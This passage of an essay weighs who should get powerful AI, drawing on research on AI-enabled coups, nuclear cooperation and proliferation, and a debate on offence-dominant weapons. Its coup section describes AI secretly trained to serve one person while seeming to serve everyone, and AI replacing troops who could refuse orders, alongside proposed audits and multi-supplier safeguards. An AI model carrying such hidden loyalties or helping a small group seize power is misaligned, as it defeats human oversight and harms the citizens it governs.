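Emergency controls could leave a few officials with AI that nobody else has. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, might use such AI to take over a country. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, developing weapons and carrying out cyberattacks. Forethought, which published the report, says the people most likely to attempt a coup with it are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

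At present, soldiers and officials can stop a coup by refusing to take part. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace staff with AI that is loyal only to them. Someone could secretly train an AI to serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone. Or a few officials could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

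In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, a 2025 interview by Robert Wiblin, Davidson describes three kinds of takeover. Soldiers could turn an existing army against the government, a private group could build its own automated force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the courts and other checks on power. The last might be the hardest to recognise, because each step could look legal. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI would pose a similar danger, because a private force would not need a government's help.

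Nobody has carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI that is reliable enough to replace people in armies and ministries. But several of the proposed safeguards would be useful even if such AI is never built. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one model would not affect them all. They also propose audits for such loyalties and rules that give several institutions access to the strongest systems. Personal agents for citizens would add less protection, because they might help people expose a plot but could not refuse orders on an army's behalf.

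### Arming repressive and rival states

A government that already represses its people has less need for a coup, but AI from a sharing scheme could make it harder to remove. Donors could refuse to help such a government, though the record of nuclear aid suggests that they often choose recipients for strategic reasons.

In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states mostly helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies also tended to help other democracies. Concern about the spread of nuclear weapons explained very little of their choices. If AI donors behave the same way, a valuable ally that jails its critics could still receive AI.

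Governments can also change after the aid arrives. In 1967 the United States supplied a research reactor to Iran, then ruled by the Shah, an ally. Revolutionaries overthrew him in 1979, and the new government inherited the reactor. A donor can withdraw a hosted AI model after a revolution, but it cannot recall chips or weights it has handed over.

Spreading AI among governments could also make them more suspicious of one another. From outside, a data centre that trains medical models may look much like one that plans cyberattacks. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* examines nuclear programmes that other states targeted, many of them officially peaceful and under international inspection. In the best-known case, inspections did not reassure Israel, which bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Inspectors would find it harder to establish the purpose of an AI model than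 that of a reactor.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. They expect no general race to adopt unsafe AI, because a country that adopts it will suffer most of the accidents itself. However, their argument excludes military AI, the area where states are most likely to compete.

### What civilian nuclear aid led to

Governments usually promise to use shared AI for peaceful purposes such as health and education. Civilian nuclear aid came with similar promises, so it offers some evidence about whether recipients keep them.

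*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and eventually build a bomb, especially if they faced a threat to their security. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, had this effect. The aid gave countries people and skills they could later use for weapons, and made a weapons programme more tempting.

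Other scholars disputed this conclusion. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann's article in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. In his own research, Kroenig links the spread of weapons to a narrower kind of help, such as bomb designs or plants that make bomb material. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller argues that a civilian programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but also makes a secret weapons project easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

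It is also hard to tell whether civilian nuclear aid leads governments to seek weapons. A government that secretly wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help first, so the ambition may sometimes come before the aid. Civilian aid may well raise the risk of weapons, but it has rarely led to them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, after more than 2,000 agreements.

One reason to expect governments to divert AI more often than nuclear technology is that nuclear technology has an obvious point at which to stop them. Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes how the United States tried for decades to keep even close partners from acquiring plants that enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, because these can also make material for bombs. A country with a power station but no such plant still lacks an essential part of a weapon. An AI system needs no equivalent conversion, so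 officials could use the same model to schedule operations and search for dissidents on the same day.

AI is harder for inspectors to track than uranium, which they can weigh, because a government can copy a model and hide the copy. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that AI lacks a physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Advanced chips partly serve as one, but a government needs far fewer of them to run a finished model than to train one.

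Miller's argument offers some reassurance here, because a government that depends on foreign chips and updates has a lot to lose if its suppliers object to what it does. But suppliers have usually applied such pressure only in response to threats to themselves or their allies. The nuclear research measures whether countries built weapons, which other states care about a great deal, and provides little evidence about what happens to citizens. A government that uses a donated model against its own critics may not alarm anyone abroad enough to act.

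### Comparing the dangers

| Danger | Who could cause it? | How large could it be? | Could anyone reverse it? | Could citizens object afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack with an open model | Anyone with the hardware and some skill | Usually one organisation, but possibly a hospital system or power grid | Mostly, though nobody can recall the model | Yes |
| Biological attack with AI's help | Probably few people now, perhaps many later | From a handful of deaths to millions | No | The survivors could, unless emergency rule stopped them |
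| Emergency control after an attack | A government, probably with public support | A whole country | Yes, if courts and elections still work | At first, but less as controls tighten |
| AI-assisted coup | A few officials, officers or company leaders | A whole country | Only with great difficulty if AI has replaced the soldiers | Probably not |
| Repression with shared AI | A government and its security services | Everyone it rules | Only if the government changes or loses the AI | Only at great risk |
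| War between states with AI | The leaders of a few countries | Possibly millions of deaths | No | Perhaps, in states that survive with free institutions |

Giving AI to governments greatly reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but each of them may be more tempted to do so. Bostrom puts the share of people who would cause mass destruction at one in a million or more. MacAskill and Hadshar, in their case for a coalition of democracies, supposed a 20 per cent chance that a given leader would try to turn a powerful AI project into an autocracy. Neither figure was measured, but if the second is right, giving AI to five leaders who act independently creates a 67 per cent chance that at least one will try.

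The worst cases from individual and government access are about equally large, since a pandemic and a war could both kill millions. The clearest difference is whether people can correct the mistake afterwards. Courts still work after most cyberattacks, and voters can demand better protection or tighter rules, but the people who would have to correct a successful coup may no longer have the power to do so. This favours individual access to capabilities whose misuse a society can survive. It doesn't justify giving everyone a capability that could let one person cause a pandemic, because voters couldn't reverse the harm.

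### Weapons with no defence

Some people think AI will eventually make "offence-dominant" weapons, which are cheap, extremely destructive and almost impossible to defend against. The online essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that only a central authority could then keep people safe. Defenders have to prepare for every possible attack, while an attacker needs only one that works and could, for example, release two diseases at once. Mutual threats can keep the peace between two superpowers, but not among thousands of people, some of them reckless. The essay therefore predicts that the United States and China will take control of the strongest AI and prevent anyone else from building it.

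Ordinary people could still use AI for medicine and other peaceful work once the authorities had removed or blocked the dangerous parts. The essay suggests that they would probably live well, even under a handful of rulers. AI would produce so much wealth that a few mildly generous rulers could give everyone a comfortable life at little cost to themselves. If those generous rulers also had weapons, their selfish colleagues would be afraid to stop them.

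A reader replied that concentrated control is the greater danger. Many people want power over others more than they want to help them, so a world run according to a few people's wishes would mostly contain abuse. The reader also rejects the idea that people are safe while the economy needs them, since slaves were valuable to their owners. On this view, ordinary people gained political rights when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and they will keep those rights only if they can still threaten their rulers. Cheap weapons that nobody can defend against would therefore be good. The reader's example is North Korea, where nuclear weapons protect the government from foreigners and the people have no way to threaten it.

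This argument resembles Orwell's rule about cheap weapons. But firearms are only part of the explanation for democracy, and many governments with armed populations have been brutal. More importantly, arming every citizen threatens other citizens as well as the government. In the earlier example where only the government had AI, citizens raised their share from 20 to 35 by threatening to lower the government's fallback to 40. But if living among people with the same weapons also lowered the citizens' own fallback from 10 to −30, they would receive only 15.

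The case for central control has a similar gap. Central control protects people from terrorists but leaves them dependent on rulers they can neither remove nor resist. The essay favors permanently guaranteeing everyone's welfare and political rights from the start, but the rulers would have to agree to this while they still had a reason to.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether defences will fail against every important threat or only some of them. The essay accepts that encryption favours the defender, but argues that one weapon with no defence would be enough to require central control. That follows only if the weapon can't be stopped without controlling AI. If making the weapon also required a rare material or specialised equipment, governments could restrict those instead and leave citizens with their AI. They would not have that option if it required only a model and ordinary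 household goods, and Bostrom's choice between mass surveillance and mass destruction would then be much harder to avoid.
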